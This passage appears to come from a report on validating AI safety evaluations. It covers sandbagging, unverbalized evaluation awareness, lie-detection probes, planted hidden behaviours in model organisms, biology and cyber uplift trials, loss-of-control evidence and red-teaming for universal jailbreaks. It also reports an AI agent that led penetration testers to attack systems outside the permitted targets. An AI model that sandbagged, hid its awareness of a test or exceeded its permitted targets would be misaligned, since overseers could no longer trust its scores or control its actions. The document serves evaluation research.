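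A laboratory that wants an accurate capability score may not need to know whether the model was sandbagging. It could train the model on a few correct answers, test it again and use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend something similar for now. A context-of-use statement would have to include the method's limits. The method failed when the training answers came from a different test, and the researchers tried it only on questions with clear right answers. Underperformance that researchers trained into a model may also be easier to undo than underperformance that serves the model's own goals.

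A model could also behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Developers usually measure this evaluation awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but models can recognise tests more often while mentioning them less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When the AI Security Institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% of interactions with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6.

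To know when a model had recognised a test without saying so, Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. They built each tool on the original model so that no tool could learn what the sign meant. They then checked whether the tools could predict the sign from the trained model's activations before it appeared.

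They scored the tools by AUC, the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the property than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. The best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts, and the best question for the activation oracle scored 0.63. The Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words, reached 0.72 at best. None was consistently better than chance, and each was close to 0.5 on at least one set. These figures overstate the tools' performance because they are for the versions that did best on the same prompts.

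However, the section sign is an imperfect answer key. It appeared on 99.7% of the questions from one multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. It matched the original model's remarks about exam-like questions but not its remarks about suspicious requests. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether tools can detect that a model has recognised an exam. That should be an easy case, so the failure is more discouraging. But the result is for one model, and a tool trained on better examples might succeed.

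### Probes for deliberate lies

Probes have done much better at the narrower task of detecting lies. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained them on 163,016 transcripts, about half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. In one test, two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal, one falsely and the other truthfully. The researchers removed the models' reasoning so that the texts had the same structure, and the best probe still separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995. At a threshold set on data like its training examples, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

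An earlier team found probes ineffective in the same setting, so the improvement may come from the larger training set or the more elaborate probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately left out statements that are true but misleading. A laboratory could therefore use their result to support a claim about lies, but not about deception in general.

A probe with a high AUC can also have a poor detection rate at the threshold a laboratory would use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases with false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with false alarms on 1%. The invented probe in the earlier context-of-use table allows only 0.1%. *AgentDecept* may be a hard test, because its probe read the activations of one model replaying what another had done. But a 3% false-alarm rate would also be too high for routine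 monitoring, because nearly all transcripts are honest.

The kind of deception matters too. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes 16 probes, each trained on a different type, such as evasion or forgery. The matching probe was among the three best for 8 of the 16 types, compared with 3 expected by chance. Specialised training clearly helps, but not reliably enough to qualify a probe based on the type of deception it was trained to detect. Qualification would have to rest on each probe's measured results.

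### How many models a perfect score needs

Suppose a tool finds the hidden behaviour in every model it is tried on. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because a short run of successes can be luck. If the miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *m*, that chance must be 5% or less, so:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *m*)

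For a miss rate of 5%, this gives 58.4, so the tool needs 59 cases without a miss. If it misses one, it needs 93 cases in total.

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A perfect score on all 56 AuditBench models would therefore only show that the miss rate is below 5.2%. This assumes that the 56 results are independent, but the models share 14 behaviours, with four versions of each. If a tool that finds flattery in one version always finds it in the other three, there are only 14 independent cases, and the limit rises to 19%. The true limit is probably between these two figures. A standard correction from survey statistics divides 56 by 1 + 3*r*, where *r* is the correlation between versions of the same behaviour. With a correlation of 0.5, the benchmark is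 equivalent to about 22 independent cases, and the limit is about 13%.

Counting every run would be a worse mistake, because repeated runs on one model mostly show how consistently the tool works on that model. With 16 runs on each model, a tool with a perfect score would have 896 successes, which would seem to show a miss rate below 0.3%.

What counts as a case depends on the claim. A laboratory that wants to monitor one named model can learn a lot from many conversations with it, but qualifying a method for a whole class of models requires testing many different models. The comparison of lies and honest denials used two model organisms, so it gives little evidence of how the probe would perform on a third. The final sandbagging game had two underperformers, so even if the investigators had caught both, the miss rate could have been as high as 78%. Taylor and colleagues recognise this and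 offer no statistical guarantees.

### Whether planted behaviour resembles natural behaviour

These limits apply only if the test models resemble the models the tool will later be used on, and the main objection to model organisms is that they may not. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave unusual traces in its activations, which would make the behaviour easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training. A planted behaviour could also be harder to find. The team that prepared the sandbagging game was trying to defeat the investigators, whereas a model that had learned to sandbag by accident might reveal this in its written reasoning.

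Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They made 61 models using seven training methods, and trained 96 more on answers from models that already showed a quirk. They tried to make all versions of a quirk appear equally often, so that a tool would not succeed on one version merely because that version showed the quirk more.

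Activation oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time on models that had learned from those models' answers. The figure was 10.8% for the most realistic method, in which the researchers mixed the quirk into the data for a stage of the model's original training. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so the gaps are unlikely to be random variation. The models were tiny by current standards, with about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. But the tool's score depended on how the researchers had made the test models, which supports the objection.

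Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained by many different methods, and matching how strongly those models show the hidden behaviour. This makes it harder for a tool to succeed by detecting the traces of one training method. Behaviour that arises naturally could still differ from all the planted versions.

A second reply is to test the tools on unmodified models. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in such models and found its causes by editing the prompts. Google's Gemma model misdescribed the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors.

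The researchers then asked an AI predictor whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in words did not improve its predictions on either model tested. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it has nothing to do with the current prompt. If a model is hiding a secret word, for example, the word may show up in its activations even though nobody has mentioned it. The cause of a natural error is usually in the prompt, so it does not stand out.

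This is good evidence that success on planted quirks doesn't carry over to explaining natural mistakes. It is weaker evidence about concealed aims, because a hidden loyalty in an unmodified model might stand out just as a planted one does. The test is also a stand-in for harder problems, such as finding out whether a model silently recognised that it was being tested. Editing the prompt can't settle that question, but it can reveal the answer in this test without an interpretability tool.

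Probes may carry over better if someone can label natural examples. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 400 medical messages in which physicians had judged whether the patient was in danger. An unmodified Qwen model recognised 65 of the 144 dangerous cases, but a probe on its activations separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. The comparison may overstate the probe's advantage, because one physician had written 200 of the messages, and 132 of those were dangerous, compared with 12 of the 200 real ones. A classifier that could only tell invented messages from real ones would therefore reach an AUC of about 0.83.

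Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the model's mistakes by changing its activations. Their best attempt corrected 19 of the 79 answers that had missed a danger, but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. A tool that detects a problem well may therefore be of little use for fixing it.

### Blind trials in nuclear inspection

Engineers who inspect nuclear reactors have dealt with a similar objection for decades. They use ultrasound to search thick steel for cracks, and they can't cut open a working reactor to see what they missed. In the PISC II trials, which ended in 1984, 50 teams from 15 countries examined four steel assemblies containing 120 defects, most of them artificial. The organisers then cut up the assemblies to check what was inside. Crutzen reports in *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test* that they also compared echoes from their artificial cracks with echoes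 from real fatigue cracks, and found them similar enough for a fair test. AI researchers could similarly compare the activations of planted and natural cases, but they have few confirmed natural cases.

PISC II also showed that easy test pieces can mislead. The hardest defects to find were smooth cracks with sharp edges, which matter most for the vessel's strength, but inspectors were calibrating their equipment on blocks with rounder flaws. Crutzen concluded that such a block could be used to set up the equipment but not to verify that a procedure would find cracks. By the same reasoning, a laboratory shouldn't validate an auditing tool only on AuditBench's document-trained models.

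Results depended on the inspectors as well as the equipment. In PISC II, procedures generally did better when teams had more time and highly qualified staff. In a later trial reported by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, team performance was "highly variable". EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, reported in *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008) that examiners certified to find one type of crack had an average pass rate of only 57% when they retook the test. Replacing the AI agent with people is therefore unlikely to eliminate the tool-to-agent gap by itself.

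European nuclear operators have turned this experience into a qualification method. Inspectors often can't make enough flawed test pieces to prove detection statistically, so the current version, ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), combines trials with a technical justification. This is a written case based on physics, calculations, laboratory studies and field experience. The trials normally include the flaws that experts expect to be hardest to find, and the justification has to show why the results would hold for other possible flaws.

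ENIQ prefers open trials for the procedure and equipment, in which inspectors may know about the flaws but must explain their results in full. Blind trials then show whether inspectors can get good results in practice. In an international programme, the NRC similarly used open tests for new techniques and blind tests for established ones. For AI, a developer could use open model organisms such as AuditBench's to improve a tool, and a qualification body could keep a separate set private for the final trial.

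For blind trials, ENIQ wants the organisers to cover the identification marks on test pieces, lock up the drawings, watch the inspectors continuously and stop them taking data away. Nobody should reuse practice pieces in a blind trial. The organisers should include enough sound sections, which AuditBench lacks, to limit the effect of luck. If a procedure can detect a flaw but can't measure its size, the certificate has to state that limit.

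The method leaves a good deal to judgement. *Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the European Methodology* points out that the method has no explicit rule for weighing the written justification against the trial results. That problem would be worse for AI, because nobody can yet calculate how an intention to deceive changes a model's activations in the way engineers can calculate how the angle of a crack changes an echo. The written justification for an AI tool would therefore be weaker, and more of the evidence would have to come from trials. Fortunately, copying a model costs far less than building a flawed steel vessel, although each new kind of hidden behaviour still takes work to plant and check.

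### Uses that today's evidence could support

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it improves, compared with simpler methods and in realistic settings. By that standard, the best candidate for qualification is a probe used to choose which transcripts staff read first. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, agents secretly worked on a second task. The best probes reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that read only the agents' actions. The gain is small, but the probes cost far less to run. A missed transcript would do limited harm if staff also read a random sample. The laboratory would still have to check the probe on its own model, at the threshold it planned to use, and restrict the claim to deliberate false statements.

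Auditors could also use several of these tools to find leads. The evidence is stronger for the automated prompting tools, but activation readers sometimes help a great deal. On one set of AuditBench models, the agent identified a hidden hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The auditor would then have to confirm each lead by getting the model to show the behaviour.

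Retraining a model on correct answers could become a required elicitation step before capability tests with clear right answers. It would be qualified for reducing the effect of sandbagging on the score. Evidence from the sandbagging game doesn't support using retraining to accuse a model of sandbagging or to declare that a model never sandbags.

No tool in these studies has enough evidence behind it to show that a model has no hidden behaviour. The best one in AuditBench failed in 42% of runs, and nobody measured how often it would report hidden behaviour in a model that had none. Laboratories can't yet reliably establish that a model was unaware of a test, so they shouldn't treat a probe that detects nothing as proof that good behaviour in the test was genuine. A laboratory can report that it used the tool and found nothing, as long as it keeps every other check it would have made without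 the tool. Aviation sets a similar limit for its most critical software, where a tool at the lowest qualification level can't justify dropping other checks.

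## Linking dangerous-capability scores to real-world harm

Researchers can check an interpretability tool by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether the tool finds it, but testing whether a biology evaluation predicts an epidemic in the same way would require causing one. A developer who calls a model safe because it scored low on a dangerous-capability evaluation is therefore using the score as a surrogate endpoint, as osteoporosis researchers use bone density in place of fractures.

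Inferring real-world harm from a dangerous-capability score requires three assumptions. The first is that a model with a higher score is better at realistic tasks, and not only at test questions. The second is that people who use the model do better at those tasks than people with just a search engine. The third is that their extra ability makes serious harm more likely. Recent trials have tested whether people do better with AI, but the third assumption rests on expert judgement.

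### Prentice's conditions

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a valid surrogate, which researchers usually check through four conditions. If *Z* is the treatment a patient receives, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the outcome that matters, the conditions are:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate: P(*S* | *Z*) ≠ P(*S*).
2. The treatment changes the outcome: P(*Y* | *Z*) ≠ P(*Y*).
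3. The surrogate is associated with the outcome: P(*Y* | *S*) ≠ P(*Y*).
4. Once we know the surrogate, the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome: P(*Y* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*Y* | *S*).

The last condition is the hardest to meet because it requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect. The count of extra heartbeats used to judge heart-rhythm drugs in the 1980s failed it, because the drugs killed patients in ways the count did not reflect. Even a large trial can't fully prove that a surrogate meets this condition, because the trial may miss a small effect that the surrogate doesn't capture.

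For a biology benchmark, *Z* is the AI model a person uses, *S* is the model's score, and *Y* is whether the person causes serious harm. The last condition means that two models with equal scores are equally dangerous. This would be false if one were better at explaining things to a beginner, or at spotting a mistake in a photograph of an experiment.

Researchers cannot check dangerous-capability scores against actual harm, because they must not help people cause it and it is too rare to study by observation. Suppose the yearly chance of a deliberately caused epidemic is 1% without a given model and 2% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would have to observe about 2,300 years with the model and another 2,300 without it.

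Researchers can measure a substitute outcome, such as whether novices complete a safe laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one, but somebody must then judge what success at the safe task implies about real-world harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future trial result in which AI made novices five times as successful with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw a real trial's results and one another's answers, but the forecasts could still be wrong.

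### Uplift trials in biology and cybersecurity

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 57 biology novices worked through eight sets of benchmark questions and computer tasks, with or without access to mid-2025 models such as OpenAI's o3. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory work, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI. Virologists working without AI had scored 22.2%.

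Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate overall (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is still a large gain, at roughly three and a half times. However, the virology result depends on very few participants, because just ten people answered all the written questions, alternating between the two conditions.

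*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, which the research group Active Site ran in a real laboratory. The group randomly gave 77 novices access to the internet and AI models with their safety filters off, and another 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

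Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI therefore probably helped somewhat, but the trial did not establish this.

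*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study of planning rather than laboratory work. Amazon asked 527 non-experts, about 140 of them in biology, to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had a pre-release model and others only a search engine. Experts rated the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. Gupta and colleagues counted a gain as material if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the rating scale, both when people wrote a plan with the model and when they used it to revise an old one. They found a material gain only for radiological plans, and it disappeared when Amazon added safeguards and retested.

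In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes asking what the researchers measured in any AI evaluation and which claims that measurement supports. Amazon's researchers measured how experts rated written plans. Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings can't show whether a person could have followed them.

Cybersecurity researchers can let people attempt the real task, because a company can build a network for them to attack. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorized attempt to break into a system and find its weaknesses. They paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI coding agent. After eight hours, the testers with AI had found an average of 15.3 security problems, compared with 5.6 for the others. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI found more.

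The AI group also got deeper into the network. Thirteen of them found a problem on an internal machine, compared with three of those working alone, a difference of 50 percentage points (rough 95% interval 24 to 76 points, ignoring the pairing). The agent also led more testers to attack systems outside the permitted targets (15 with AI, compared with two without it).

| Trial | Participants | Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Effect (95% interval) |
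|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | Accuracy on biology questions and computer tasks | About 5% | Over 17% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 biology novices | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Expert ratings of written plans | Varies by measure | Varies by measure | Material gain in one of four fields, not biology |
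| Yu and colleagues | 40 testers in 20 pairs | Finding a problem on an internal machine | 15% | 65% | 50 points (about 24 to 76) |

### Whether scores predicted the results

The biology benchmarks were a good guide to what novices could do at a computer, but not in a laboratory. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the leading model on the Virology Capabilities Test scored 43.8%, about twice the virologists' 22.1%. Domain experts and practised forecasters who had not seen the laboratory trial's results expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. They overestimated both the benefit of AI and the novices' chances of finishing without it.

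A model's score when working alone can overstate or understate what people can do with its help. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so the novices didn't get the full benefit of the models' ability. In the penetration test by Yu and colleagues, the agent working alone scored 76 on a severity-weighted scale, above the average of 66 for people using it. But it found nothing on the internal machines, which most of those people reached. Yu and colleagues ran the agent alone only once, so another run might have gone further.

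Amazon's study roughly tests Prentice's last condition. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans improved materially. If instruction quality captured everything that mattered, the two fields should have had similar results. The difference may partly reflect the strict definition of a material gain, since some measures for the chemical plans nearly met it.

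Four trials with four different outcomes are too few to measure how closely scores track uplift. The FDA accepted bone density after researchers had pooled 52 trials. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose something similar for AI:

*U* ~ β₁*BM*₁ + β₂*BM*₂ + … + βₙ*BM*ₙ

Here *U* is the uplift measured in a trial, or performance with AI divided by performance without it. Each *BM* is the model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight estimated from earlier trials. A developer could forecast a new model's uplift from its scores, and run a trial only as a spot check or when the forecast was worrying. Researchers would need comparable trials of many more than five models to estimate the weights for five benchmarks.

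Vaccaro and colleagues suggest requiring that performance on a harmless task standing in for a dangerous one explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks (an *R*² above 0.25). That could be enough for choosing tasks for further research, but it would be a weak basis for releasing a model, because up to three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained.

More realistic benchmarks may better predict real-world outcomes. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI built the test because existing ones use charts and images chosen for publication, which may be clearer than what people see in a laboratory. Researchers would still have to compare scores on the new test with how people perform when using the same models.

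### What it means when a trial finds no effect

A trial that is too small can miss a real effect. Active Site planned for 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but fewer than 7% did. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Vaccaro and colleagues think safety trials should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They give a fivefold increase as an example. With a base rate of 6.6% and a one-sided test, a trial would need about 45 people per group to have that chance of detecting a fivefold increase, and about 440 to detect a doubling. The laboratory trial was therefore large enough to detect a fivefold increase but far too small for a doubling.

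When a trial finds no significant difference, they recommend equivalence testing, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. The confidence interval for the laboratory trial has an upper limit of 2.62. A developer could use it to argue that mid-2025 models did not make these novices three times as successful, but could not use it to rule out a doubling. Whoever qualifies such a trial would have to decide in advance which of these claims a release decision requires.

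The study may also have found no effect because elicitation was weak. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More practice might have helped, although participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and chats. One task began with choosing materials, which people could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with the right choice. Only 12 of them finished the task, so hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones,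 and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

The 29 participants may have been more able than the others, who might not have reached 41% even with better advice. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. This weakens the idea that a lack of hands-on skill will keep protecting us.

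A trial can also overstate the danger. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone acting alone would have to obtain. The result could therefore be too low for someone skilled at using AI and too high for someone without a laboratory.

A trial's result also depends on what the control group uses. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a biological attack with either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3. The company says the study was not statistically significant. Even a large trial of this kind could show at most that Beam adds little to what people already have. If every developer compared its model with the latest one on the market, the risk could rise a little with each release without any single trial revealing it.

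### Old trials and new models

Participants in the laboratory trial used models from the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, four new frontier models were released while the trial was running. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and another biology benchmark $2.9 million, so money is not the main reason for the shortage of trials. METR attributes the shortage to a lack of people who can run them.

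Outside testers usually have much less time than an eight-week trial would take. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that the group received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and delivered its final report 18 days later, on 13 November, four days before the release.

SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological ability. That comparison doesn't show that the 2025 trial result applies to the new model, because many small improvements may have accumulated since the models in the trial. To apply a trial result to a newer model, a developer would have to compare that model directly with the ones in the trial.

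METR proposes running trials about twice a year, testing several models at once, and relying on benchmarks in between. This assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards if the next trial produces worrying results. That assumption doesn't hold for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies.

### Evidence about loss of control

Some safety claims concern what a model might do by itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could make a model hard to control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently rated each study's construct validity, content validity (whether the test covers the whole concept) and external validity (whether the result carries over to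 real use).

They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that there is some evidence for it, but that evidence has serious weaknesses. This is not a probability estimate. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. The only two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. No study had high external validity, because all used artificial settings.

The ratings left out criterion validity, which is how well a test agrees with an accepted measure of the real outcome. Loss of control has no such measure, because researchers have no agreed set of real cases to check a test against. Prentice's conditions are untestable for epidemics for the same reason. Uuk and colleagues add that high external validity may be impossible to achieve for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test would itself be unsafe.

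Some of the review's verdicts are fragile. It rates situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as weakly implausible, but more generous scoring could change that to weakly plausible. The review also covers models only up to mid-2025, and the AI Security Institute's later results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that at least one part of situational awareness, a model recognising when it is being tested, is now common.

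### What developers publish about their tests

Outsiders can't judge any of these links unless a developer explains how it ran a test. In 2025, researchers proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers following it would report details such as the number of questions, how they elicited the answers, how human experts did, and which results would rule a danger in or out.

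*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard, which all three researchers had helped to write. Of 23 criteria, they found 16 that at least one report met fully or in part. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full and stating what would have disproved the developer's conclusion. For the best-documented test in each report, the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, the Claude report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

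These reports predate the standard, so the comparison describes normal practice in early 2025, not a failure to comply. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available, which suggests other developers disclosed less.

The omissions could change how a reader understands a result. OpenAI's report gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the new model appeared not to have improved. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio later asked the models to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google's report gave no expert scores for comparison. Reed and colleagues found that Gemini beat experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the others.

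A body that qualifies tests would need full reporting to compare results from different developers. Stating in advance what result would disprove their claim would also stop developers from moving the cut-off after seeing the score. Full reporting doesn't, however, make a benchmark a better surrogate for real-world harm.

### Whether a test can show that a model cannot do something

A success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach. Some people therefore conclude that capability tests can only set a lower bound on a model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart's doubt that testers can find the true limit of those abilities supports this view, as does the possibility of sandbagging.

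Others think a test can support a "cannot" claim while the model is far below the level of concern. METR accepts that biology benchmarks helped developers rule out risks as long as models did worse than experts. Reed and colleagues call expert performance a natural threshold for ruling out risks.

Suppose a new model scores 10% on a test where experts score 50%, and months of work on similar models have never raised a score by more than 15 points. Better elicitation might bring the new model to 25%, half the experts' score. People who accept the "cannot" claim trust the 15-point figure, while those who reject it think a new technique, or an ability the model is hiding, could add much more.

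The sceptics are right that a score alone gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. But with good evidence on how much elicitation can raise the score, a developer could reasonably claim that people can't use known methods to get dangerous help from the model. The claim should expire when those methods improve. It is much weaker for harm that a model might cause by itself, because a model that hides its ability could score far below a dangerous level despite being able to reach it.

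In biology, written tests no longer show a safety margin. Leading models had overtaken virologists on them by 2025, and METR concludes that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess the risk. The laboratory trial did find a margin in practical work, where about 19 in 20 novices with AI failed to complete the core tasks. This result supports a claim about the models and novices in the trial, but the errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found suggest that the margin may already be smaller.

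### Decisions that scores and trials could inform

The best-supported use of a high biology score is to prompt an uplift trial or stronger safeguards. A developer could qualify a benchmark for this use because a false alarm would do far less harm than a missed danger. METR advises developers to have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed, since filters can take months to build.

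A low score could justify skipping a trial if the model scores well below expert level even after strong elicitation. This approach might suit a small model with a narrow purpose. The context-of-use statement should give how far the model falls below expert level, the evidence on how much elicitation can add, and a date for checking both again.

A laboratory trial could support a release decision about the models it tested, for users similar to its participants, but it would rule out only effects above the upper limit of its confidence interval. A developer might extend the result to a new model that does no better than the tested ones on a range of benchmarks, though few new frontier models would meet that condition.

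Positive findings need less evidence than claims of safety. In a study of 40 people, Yu and colleagues showed that an AI agent helps penetration testers, and a developer with a similar or stronger model should assume that the model helps attackers too. Tests for deception or self-copying can justify closer monitoring when a model shows the behaviour, but nobody has validated these tests well enough to treat the absence of the behaviour as proof of safety.

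The evidence does not support using the invented biology benchmark in the earlier table to release a model without an uplift trial. A leading model would probably not meet the benchmark's threshold anyway, because it would have to score below biology graduates. If one did, the developer would first have to explain why it scored so much lower than the models of 2025.

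## Qualifying a red-teaming protocol

A developer can release a model capable of giving dangerous help if safeguards stop users from getting it. For example, the developer might train the model to refuse dangerous requests and filter its answers. Red-teamers look for jailbreaks, which are ways past these safeguards, especially universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests.

A benchmark puts the same questions to every model, but red-teamers invent their attacks as they go. Two tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 show how much their results can differ. The research non-profit FAR.AI attacked the flagship version with an automated toolkit and found no universal jailbreak. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker using the toolkit would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)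 found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of its testing, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

AISI and FAR.AI had different skills and access. AISI's experts could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that decides what to block, and they learned immediately what the filters had flagged. Ordinary attackers can't see either. OpenAI also worked on fixes for the jailbreaks AISI reported, so FAR.AI may have faced stronger safeguards.

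Incentives can affect the result too. A bounty usually pays only for successes, so participants have little reason to keep trying a hard target or to record the hours they spent failing. A contractor that hopes the developer will hire it again may be reluctant to call a borderline finding serious.

A qualification body would want to know how much the result changes when another team repeats the exercise. There is little evidence on this, partly because evaluators usually test each red-team scenario only once, as AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* acknowledges.

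### What the protocol has to fix

The hypothetical protocol in the earlier context-of-use table gave 20 testers 40 hours each. The fuller version below, also hypothetical, specifies seven things that could change the result.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker profile | A skilled individual with no inside knowledge of the safeguards |
| Budget | 800 tester-hours and $50,000 of model use |
| Access | Ten testers have a customer's access, and ten also see the filters' decisions |
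| Version | The exact model, filters and settings that the public will get, frozen during the test |
| Success | Usable help on any of ten listed tasks, which a second tester can obtain again |
| Stopping rule | Testing ends when the hours run out, whatever the testers have found |
| Reporting | Every failure, every tester's hours, and every departure from the protocol |

The protocol gives half the testers an advantage over outsiders, for the same reason as in elicitation. If they succeed, the developer still needs the other half's results to judge whether an ordinary customer could do the same.

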